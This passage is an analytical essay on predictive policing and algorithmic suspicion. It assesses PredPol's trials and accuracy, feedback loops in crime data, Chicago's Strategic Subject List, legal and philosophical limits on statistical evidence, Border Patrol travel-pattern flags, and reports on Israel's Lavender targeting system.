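*Epistemologies of predictive policing* distinguishes three approaches to crime forecasting, which it calls mathematical social science, social physics and machine learning. PredPol seems closest to social physics, because its formula describes how crimes cluster without any theory of why. Risk terrain modelling starts from criminological ideas about what makes a place dangerous. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots, and community groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces. Machine-learning tools use many more facts, such as the season, holidays and sporting events, according to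 the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). They may forecast well, but it can be hard to work out why they rank a square highly. Anyone with the crime reports could explain why PredPol ranked a square highly, but only by saying that crimes had happened there before.

### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the formula in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. They were not neutral, since two of the seven had co-founded PredPol, five held stock in it, and the other two worked for police forces that took part.

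The design was still good. Each day, the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately predicted which squares would have burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. A random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

To measure accuracy without the influence of patrols, Mohler and colleagues checked each method in one division, Southwest, on the days when officers had the other method's map. They ran a similar test in two areas of Kent, in England, where officers saw neither map and the target crimes also included criminal damage. This is the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares:

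| | Southwest | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Analyst | 2.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Map of the past week's crime | 2.9% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Random squares | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The algorithm clearly beat the analysts. It also saved them work, since they spent between one and a half and four hours a day choosing squares. But the analysts did no better than a simple map of the past week's crime, so they were a weak comparison.

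The algorithm's squares also changed much less than the analyst's. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's squares were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The Los Angeles analysts picked squares based on recent crimes, while the algorithm mostly kept to places with a long record of crime. A map that ranked squares by the past year's total would have the same advantage, but the trial does not report how such a map would have done. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat standard crime maps, but those studies used historical data.

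The evidence that PredPol reduced crime is weaker. Officers patrolled the squares whenever they had time, and Mohler and colleagues compared the minutes they spent there with the number of crimes in the division that day. On days with the algorithm's maps, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction. The reduction with the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

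The random draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the squares. On a day with many crimes, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol the squares, so days with more patrol time could have less crime even if the patrols prevented none.

A simpler comparison, of crime counts on the days each map was used, avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, officers had the algorithm's map on 62 days and the analyst's on another 62. The division recorded 346 of the target crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The trial was too short to rule out a small benefit from the algorithm, but these figures give little sign of one.

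Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant difference between the two sets of maps.

### Was PredPol "terrible" in Plainfield?

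The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for their first year of PredPol and hardly used it. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts for the city with crime reports. It counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that square during that shift. Fewer than 100 forecasts (less than 0.5%) were correct. For robberies and serious assaults, 32 out of 5,722 were correct (0.6%), and for burglaries, 0.1% were.

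These numbers alone are weak evidence that the program forecast badly, because it made 80 forecasts a day in a city that had about one crime a day of the types it was forecasting. Plainfield recorded only 139 robberies and serious assaults in the whole period. Even if each had matched one forecast, the success rate for those crimes would have been only 2.4%.

The Los Angeles forecasts that beat the analysts would also have scored very poorly by this measure. In Southwest, the algorithm chose about 4,700 squares on the days of the accuracy test, and 46 crimes happened in them, so at most about 1% of those forecasts were correct.

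A hit rate needs a comparison. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) concludes that the forecasts were "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but does not calculate how well darts would have done. A rough calculation is possible. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and The Markup allowed each forecast a square 600 feet wide, which is about 1/465 of the city. The 139 robberies and assaults over 297 days come to about 0.22 per shift of 11 and a quarter hours. The chance that a random square would contain one during a shift is therefore:

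0.22 / 465 ≈ 1 in 2,100

For robberies and assaults, 5,722 random guesses would have produced about three hits, while the program produced 32. For burglaries, random guesses would have produced about four hits, and the program correctly forecast at least eight. The robbery and assault forecasts were therefore more than ten times as good as chance, and the burglary forecasts were about twice as good.

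But beating chance is easy because crime is so concentrated. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Marking those blocks on a map would do about 11 times better than chance without a forecasting formula, although the study identified them with hindsight. We can't tell from Plainfield's results whether PredPol was better than such a map, because The Markup didn't test one. Elgin, Illinois, also used PredPol, and its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in 2019 that many officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

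Even a forecast that is much better than chance may not be worth acting on. Officers in Plainfield would have had to watch about 180 of the squares for a whole shift to be present for one robbery or assault. The criminologist David Weisburd reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders. He told The Markup that sending police where no crime will happen is destructive, because bad things can happen when police arrive.

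PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a forecast location. Among more than 23,000 forecasts, some will be close to a crime by chance, so such stories are not evidence for or against the forecasts' accuracy.

### An empty square: error or deterrence?

The Markup could test PredPol's forecasts in Plainfield only because the police had ignored them. When officers follow the forecasts, finding no crime in a predicted area may mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol deterred it.

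Suppose a program picks 100 squares in which ten burglaries would happen if nobody intervened, and patrols prevent four of them, so the records show six. A worse program picks 100 squares in which only six burglaries would happen, and patrols prevent none, so the records also show six. Nobody can tell from the crime reports which program forecast better, and a company can present every square with no reported burglary as a success.

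The same ambiguity affects the Los Angeles results. In Southwest, 4.7% of crimes fell in the algorithm's squares when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected patrols to lower this share. But the percentages represent 46 and 38 crimes, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Courts have a similar problem, since nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. The police can solve it more easily, because leaving a square without an extra patrol for a day is much less risky than releasing someone who seems dangerous. They can withhold some forecasts from patrols, as in Kent. They can also choose at random which forecast squares get extra patrols. Crime in the squares without extra patrols then shows how accurate the forecasts are, and comparing the two groups shows how the patrols affect crime.

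Plainfield unintentionally came close to testing the forecasts as if they had been kept secret from police, because officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 squares in the full set. The Markup left those squares out. Leaving out visited squares would not work in a city where officers followed the program more closely. They would probably skip the squares they thought were safe, so the remaining forecasts would look less accurate than the full set. The Markup had asked 38 police departments for records of which squares their officers visited, and only Plainfield provided enough for an analysis.

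### How patrols can feed the forecast

Patrols also affect the data a program uses to make its next forecast. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police have recorded 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with the higher total, where it finds and records one crime. Nobody records crime in the other district.

| | First district | Second district | First district's share |
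|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| After 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |

A difference of one crime, which may have been luck, has turned into what looks like overwhelming evidence. The forecasts would seem right every day to anyone who checked them against the records.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on the records for every day of 2011. The formula would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

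They then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added these crimes to the data. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted areas and other areas kept growing. The study used real police records, but the 20% is an assumption, so the result shows what could happen, not what did happen in Oakland.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that the problem arises even if police don't always choose the district with the higher total. In their model, an officer picks a district at random each day, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. If two districts have 11 and 10 recorded crimes, the officer goes to the first with probability 11/21.

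When the two districts have equal crime, the first district's share of the records eventually settles at a random level, whose likely range depends on the starting totals. If the totals start at 11 and 10, the share will probably settle between 30% and 75%. Collecting more data in the same way will not correct the share.

The result is more extreme when the two districts' crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to the first district and an 11% chance in the second. Each recorded crime leads to more visits, and each visit may add another record, so both totals grow like savings with compound interest. The second district's total grows faster and eventually becomes so much larger that the officer goes almost only there, although it has just 52% of the crime.

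Even if officers should go where there is more crime, the police would come to believe that the first district had almost no crime, and they would not notice if crime there increased.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some records of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share of them in the places police visit most. Suppose police spend 90 days in one district and 10 in another, and find one crime a day in each. They would drop 90% of the 90 records from the first district and 10% of the 10 records from the second. That leaves nine records for each district, which matches their equal crime rates.

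This correction only filters the forecasting program's input, so the program itself doesn't need to change. In a simulation of PredPol with the Oakland data, the unfiltered forecasts varied greatly from run to run, while the filtered ones stayed around the correct split. But the correction depends on patrols finding crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, its totals will still be too high.

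### Crimes that victims report

PredPol had a good reply to the Oakland study. It told Mic, a news website, that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws more strictly in some neighbourhoods than in others. Brantingham and colleagues add that most place-based programs use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. A victim can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby.

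The mathematics of Ensign and colleagues supports this reply more than their conclusion suggests. They stress that victims' reports reduce the feedback without removing it. But if reports get half the weight in the data, then under their formula about 54% of patrols go to the district with the 11% rate, when the correct figure is 52%. The error is larger when the districts differ more. With their estimates for Oakland's busiest district and one chosen at random, the busiest would get 66% of patrols instead of 61%. Both results assume that victims everywhere are equally likely to report a crime.

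Victims are not all equally likely to report crimes. The Markup cites a 2012 federal survey in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to go to the police than white and higher-income victims. A program that relies on victims' reports may therefore overestimate crime in their neighbourhoods compared with others. This error doesn't have to grow over time, but excluding crimes that patrols discover would not correct it.

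Lum also answers the objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, and they expect any unevenly recorded data to cause similar problems. That is a fair warning about forecasting in general, but it does not show how large the problem was for the crimes PredPol actually forecast.

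Brantingham and colleagues looked for bias in the arrests that police made during the Los Angeles trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's squares as inside the analysts', but more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions. In Foothill they were lower in the algorithm's squares, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analysts'.

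Two of the three authors were directors of PredPol, but the study's main weakness is that it only compares the algorithm with the analysts' maps. The algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the maps did. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show whether arrests were biased with both methods. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

The Markup (2021) found that PredPol's actual forecasts for 38 places disproportionately targeted neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result, because the analysts may have sent patrols to the same kinds of neighbourhoods. Neither finding shows how much of the pattern reflects real differences in crime.

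### Trials elsewhere, and what remains in use

Researchers tested HunchLab, a machine-learning program, in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In one group, officers heard about the forecasts at the start of their shift. In another, the police assigned a marked car to the forecast squares, and in a third, an unmarked car. The last group carried on as usual. With marked cars, property crime was 31% lower than expected. But Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the study, told the National Academies that this meant only about three fewer crimes in three months across three squares. None of the approaches reduced violent crime. CrimeSolutions rates the trial "No Effects".

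Even a large effect would not have shown that the forecasts were useful, because the districts with marked cars got both a forecast and a dedicated patrol. Earlier research had found that extra patrols in high-crime places reduce crime. Measuring what forecasting adds requires comparing patrols that use forecasts with equal patrols that use a plain map of past crime. The Los Angeles trial came closer to this than the Philadelphia trial because it gave officers an alternative map.

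A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property crime, but the police had not kept up the planned patrols, so the result is weak evidence about the forecasts. In Indianapolis, patrols reduced violent crime in places that researchers had chosen using crime reports and data on drug overdoses and the costs of crime. Patrols in places chosen mainly for violent crime had no significant effect.

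*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a review by Lee and colleagues, found 161 studies of place-based forecasting that combined several sources of data. Only six tested the forecasts in real police work, and only three of those checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere. Five of the six reported some benefit. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish failures, and conclude that the evidence is too limited to call the method effective. The review excludes programs that use only police crime data, including the one tested in the Los Angeles trial.

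The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. Their inspector general had found too little data to show that it reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. A police captain in Plainfield said the department hardly used the program and so got rid of it. The company behind PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology firm, hired its engineers and took over its customers but said it had not bought the forecasting code. It had already acquired HunchLab in 2018.

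Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that few people still use the term "predictive policing", but that police software now commonly includes predictive analytics. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described the approach as promising, provided that police confirm their tools work. Outsiders can check whether the tools work only if police departments keep the daily forecasts and record which squares officers visited.

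## Chicago's Strategic Subject List: suspicion about a person

From 2012 to 2019, the Chicago police used statistical models to score people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The best-known versions were called the Strategic Subject List. Unlike PredPol, which sent patrols to a block, the list named people whom officers did not necessarily suspect of any crime. Its first version predicted only who would become a homicide victim, yet police searched it for suspects after shootings.

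### How the list worked

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the list. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first for RAND, an American research organisation. That version used only two facts about a person: how many of the people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many homicide victims were one step further away, through a shared acquaintance. It counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

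In March 2013, police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people. Headquarters staff had used both the scores and their own intelligence to decide whom to include, so the list was not simply the 426 people with the highest scores.

Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the last two versions used a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and illegal weapons, the trend in their involvement in crime, and how often they had been shot or assaulted. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang membership.

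Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one. Someone who had survived a shooting but had no arrest record did not get a score, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested. This was a serious gap in a tool for finding likely victims. In the year after the first list came out, about 21% of Chicago's homicide victims had no criminal record.

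### What the evaluations found

Three of the 426 people on the first list were among the city's 405 homicide victims within a year. The list included less than 1% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed. But their homicide rate of 0.7% was far above the 0.003% among residents with no criminal record, so the list did identify people in unusual danger.

Saunders and colleagues compared people on the Strategic Subject List with similar people who were not on it, adjusting for age, criminal record and links to homicide victims. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the list, and most told their officers to make more contact with the people on it.

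The only significant difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped solve some cases. But the result is based on only nine arrests, and headquarters staff may have chosen people they already considered dangerous, a bias the adjustment could not fully remove.

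The Inspector General called the later scores unreliable, meaning they were not a sound basis for police work. The office did not test how well they predicted shootings. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. Nobody updated the scores from August 2016 to January 2019, so people who had gone four years without an arrest kept theirs.

Many officers also misunderstood the list. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were.

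The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding period expired. They had made no plan to pay for it themselves. When they announced the decision that August, the researchers had not given them the algorithm, which they needed to run the programme alone.

### How a likely victim became a suspect

The change began when the police described the people on the list as "persons of interest", although the model had identified them as potential victims. At some meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain them for longer.

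The later versions built this confusion into the score by counting victims and offenders together. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores, or 116 people, were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If, for example, 80 of them were victims and 36 were offenders, only 9% of the 400 were offenders. An officer who saw a high score could not tell whether it reflected a risk of offending or of becoming a victim.

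Victims and offenders in Chicago's shootings overlap a great deal, so a high risk of being shot is some evidence of a risk of shooting someone else. The police still needed to validate the score for predicting who would shoot someone. Otherwise, they could become more suspicious of a man because someone had shot him.

From March 2015, officers could find the scores in arrest reports, and commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts.

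Under the "custom notification" programme, police and outreach workers visited people at risk and put them in touch with social services. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the people they visited could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. The scores that led to some of these visits counted arrests even if the person was never convicted.

### Accurate enough to help, but not to stop someone

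*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a better model, trained on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people to predict only who would be shot. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

The model was still wrong about 435 of the 500. But Heller and colleagues calculate that spending up to $123,500 on each of the 500 would be worthwhile if social services could halve their risk. That would prevent about 32 shootings at roughly $1.9 million per shooting, the same as their estimate of what a shooting costs society.

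A large Chicago trial tested whether services can do this by offering men at high risk 18 months of paid work and therapy. It found no statistically significant fall in its overall measure of serious violence, though the results were much better for men whom outreach workers had referred.

If only consequences count, acting on a prediction is justified when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the chance that the prediction is right, B is the benefit of acting if it is right, and H is the harm of acting if it is wrong. With p at 13%, B must be at least 6.7 times H. A job offer can easily meet this condition because its main cost is money, the person can refuse it, and someone who would never have been shot may still benefit from the work.

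A police stop does less good when the prediction is right and more harm when it is wrong. A 13% risk over 18 months averages about 1 in 4,200 per day, so stopping someone on a particular day will almost never prevent a shooting. The prediction is also the wrong one for a stop, because being in danger is not a crime. Saunders and colleagues say that, in general, false positives matter little when the response is benign and inexpensive, but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive.

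### The prisoners in the yard

Better accuracy would weaken these objections, but many philosophers think that even a very accurate statistic can be a poor reason to punish someone. In a standard example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while the other stands aside. A camera records the attack, but the picture is too blurred to identify anyone. If prosecutors charge a prisoner at random, there is a 99% chance that he is guilty.

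Most people think that a court should not convict him on this evidence. Yet many would accept a conviction based on a witness identifying him, even if such witnesses were right only 95% of the time. This is called the proof paradox. If the witness doesn't provide a higher probability of guilt, it is hard to explain what the witness does provide that the statistic lacks.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) answer that the witness's evidence is sensitive to the truth. If the prisoner had stood aside, the witness would probably not have identified him, but the 99% figure would have counted against him just the same. They argue that the law should care about this difference because a prisoner gains nothing by refusing to join in if the court convicts everyone who was in the yard.

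Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) looked instead for a causal link between the evidence and what the accused did. A witness who identifies an attacker normally does so because she saw him attack. The statistic has no such link to any particular prisoner, except that each attacker's participation helped bring the number of attackers to 99.

Both accounts explain why it was wrong to treat people on the Chicago list as suspects. A man's name would have been on the list even if he had nothing to do with a particular shooting, and the shooting did not cause it to be there. The list might help detectives decide where to start looking, but only evidence that depended on what he did, such as a witness statement or a phone record, could show whether he was involved.

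### A fair share of the burdens

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, starts from the complaint that statistical predictions fail to treat people as individuals. She doesn't think more personal predictions are the answer, since a model with hundreds of facts about someone is already very personal. On her account, the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, and crimes by some members of a group do not weaken the other members' claim to be left alone.

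She therefore allows predictions in criminal law only under three conditions. People must be able to control the facts that count against them. They must be able to find out what those facts are. And the benefits to them, not just to the public, must outweigh any extra burden they can't avoid.

The Chicago scores do badly on all of these. Nobody chooses to be shot, and people had little chance to learn how the police would use the scores. The people on the list had to deal with extra police contact and, as far as Saunders and colleagues could tell, were no safer for it.

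Jorgensen's conditions are aimed at burdens and may be too strict for other uses. Her first condition would bar a city from using age to decide whom to stop, because nobody can control their age, even though it is one of the best predictors of violence. That seems acceptable for stops, but it would be a bad rule for offers of help. An offer that people can freely refuse imposes hardly any burden, so her conditions are not aimed at it.

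### Is all evidence statistical?

Critics of the distinction reply that every kind of evidence depends on statistics in the end. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends a version of this view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We believe a witness because people in her position are usually right, and we trust a DNA match because very few people share a profile. An officer who stops a man running from a burgled house also relies on how often such men turn out to be burglars.

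This is right about where evidence gets its force, and is a useful warning against trusting an officer's experience merely because nobody has put a number on it. But the difference that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher describe remains. If the man had not burgled the house, he would probably not have been running from it, and if a suspect had not left the blood, his DNA would probably not match.

However, the difference is one of degree, and a brief stop requires much less evidence than a conviction. It would be unreasonable to forbid officers from using any generalisation before they speak to someone. Whether a stop is justified depends on how strongly the facts point to a crime by this person, how many innocent people share those facts, and whether anyone has checked.

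### The Border Patrol's suspicious drivers

The same issue now arises on American roads. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed how the US Border Patrol watches for smugglers far from the border. Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, record licence plates. An algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they were going and their route. Agents review the flags and may ask local police to stop a car.

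The local officer then finds another reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Officers call these "whisper stops", because they hide the tip from the driver and often from the courts. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly what the algorithm counts as an odd route, but their sources and documents mention back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region.

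In 2022, Border Patrol agents noticed that Alek Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight and driven back. He had been on a business trip. At their request, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy stopped him, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025) says the deputy questioned him for ten minutes, then called for a drug dog. Officers held him for more than an hour and found nothing. The published accounts don't make clear whether an algorithm or an agent first picked him out.

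Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, reports that the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also review people's financial activity. A tip from this work led police in Montana to stop Kyle Olson, officially because of an obstructed licence plate. He was carrying cannabis products, but one successful tip is little evidence of how often the method works.

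Claims about its accuracy differ widely. A former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned to recognise suspicious patterns. A former official elsewhere knew of no seizures that came from licence-plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

An invented example shows how hard it is to reach the 85% figure. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 short trips to the border region involve smuggling. An algorithm that flags 80 of the smugglers and 2% of everyone else will also flag 1,998 innocent drivers, so only about 4% of its flags will be right. For 85% of its flags to be right, it could flag only 14 of the 99,900 innocent drivers. The agent's figure is easier to believe if it describes the few cars he chose to have stopped after studying many more.

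### What reasonable suspicion requires

The US Constitution allows police to stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which requires less evidence than an arrest. The Supreme Court held in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that the officer must be able to point to specific facts, and in *United States v. Cortez* (1981) that those facts must give an objective basis for suspecting that particular person of a crime. The Court has not set a minimum probability for reasonable suspicion.

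Facts that look innocent on their own can together justify a stop. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the court upheld a Border Patrol stop of a minivan partly because the driver had taken a remote road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, at the time when agents changed shifts. But in *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), it rejected a stop based largely on facts such as an early flight from a city known for drugs and a lack of luggage, because they described a very large number of innocent travellers. An overnight trip from Houston to a town near the border seems closer to *Reid*.

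*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is the most helpful precedent for supporters of automated flags. A deputy checked a truck's licence plate, learned that its owner had a revoked driving licence, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The court agreed that he could assume it was the owner. So a computer record and a generalisation about drivers can justify a stop. But a flag for unusual travel, unlike that record, does not identify a specific offence.

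Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, argues that police should not let AI create the justification for their actions. That rule seems too broad if it would also rule out the check in *Glover*. More troubling is his example of an immigration officer who testified that software had led to a raid but did not know what data its recommendations came from. An officer in that position can't give a court any specific facts, only the software's conclusion.

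The word "suspicious" therefore should not be enough. The facts behind a flag might be enough if an agent can state them and few innocent drivers share them. Evidence of how often similar flags had been right would strengthen the case, although it would not satisfy Jorgensen unless drivers could also know what to avoid. The agency has argued that disclosing details would help people avoid detection. That concern is real, since a smuggler who knew that one-night trips attracted attention could stay for two nights. But secrecy also prevents innocent drivers from avoiding attention.

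Suspicion should also hold up when a little more information comes in. Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in 2025. By her account, he said that her travel patterns were suspicious and that he thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans. He took his system's lack of any record of her car there as evidence against her, but he relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a museum in the city.

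### Why courts seldom examine the flag

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop for a genuine traffic offence is lawful whatever the officer's real motive. Since almost every driver breaks some rule eventually, police can usually act on a flag without having to defend it. But they may hold the driver only as long as the traffic matter requires. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), they need reasonable suspicion to keep someone longer to wait for a drug dog. If the local officer relies on another agency's tip, that agency must have had good enough grounds, so the flag should then come under scrutiny.

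In September 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for the stop of Schott. The verdict centred on evidence that he had not committed the traffic offence and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether a travel pattern alone can justify a stop. An Oklahoma judge ruled on the search of the camera data itself. *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (Police1, 2026) reports that the judge threw out evidence in a case where a deputy had begun following a rental car only because it had California plates.

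Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the agency from checking the programme's accuracy. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that his reports usually described such tips only as "prior knowledge", so a search that finds nothing may leave no record that a flag led to it. These predictions are much easier to check than reoffending scores, because officers who search a car usually learn within the hour whether it contains contraband. The Border Patrol could record every flag, every stop that followed and what the officers found. Its parent agency told Tau and Burke that it does not discuss how it uses the technology, citing national security.

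## Lavender: marking people as targets in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that in the first weeks of the Gaza war, which began in October 2023, the army bombed people largely because a system called Lavender had marked them as likely fighters. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says Lavender is only a database for analysts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

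### What the officers described

The main account is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that the army trained Lavender on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar features, such as patterns of communication. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter.

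About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that it was right about 90% of them. The army then approved its general use. At its peak, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women.

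A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the army often bombed him there at night. Two of the officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

The officers also said Lavender's typical mistakes included marking police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people whose phone had once belonged to an operative.

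### What the IDF admits and denies

In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF denied using AI to pick out members of terrorist groups or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It published a more detailed account in June 2024, last updated in October 2026.

| | The officers | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people as likely fighters | Organises existing intelligence about operatives |
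| What a listing means | Officers treated it like a human decision | It is never enough on its own to identify a target |
| Checks on a target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | An analyst examines the evidence, an intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides on the strike |
| Civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior operative | A separate assessment for each strike, with no fixed number |

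Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about operatives in Gaza, and that analysts use it. The IDF says another tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate as possible targets.

Some of the disagreement may arise because many of the IDF's denials describe what its directives allow, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) also tries to reconcile the two sides. But the IDF also denies that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist, which directly contradicts the officers. The Conversation points out that in 2021 an Israeli intelligence official described using machine learning to sift data and produce targets in an earlier conflict with Hamas. That makes the officers' account more plausible, though the official was not talking about Lavender.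 The IDF has also not explained how a person gets into the database, which is the most important thing to know about it. If people are added because of a statistical score, their inclusion is a prediction, even if the IDF calls the system a database.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to Reuters' *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026), officers in the film described an AI-assisted system that found targets using data from thousands of hacked phones. The film isn't fully independent confirmation, because Abraham co-directed it and had already used some of the testimony in his articles.

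The IDF replied that nobody can verify who the witnesses are. It added that they had usually seen only the early intelligence stages of a longer process, Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. This is a reasonable objection to their claims about the final approval of strikes, but a weaker one to their claims about how targets are identified, because by the IDF's own account intelligence staff identify targets. A commander who weighs the choice of bomb and the risk to neighbours may never re-examine whether the target is a fighter.

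The army may have had doubts of its own. According to a Washington Post report summarised by the Jerusalem Post, senior officers had debated the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

### What "90% accurate" could mean

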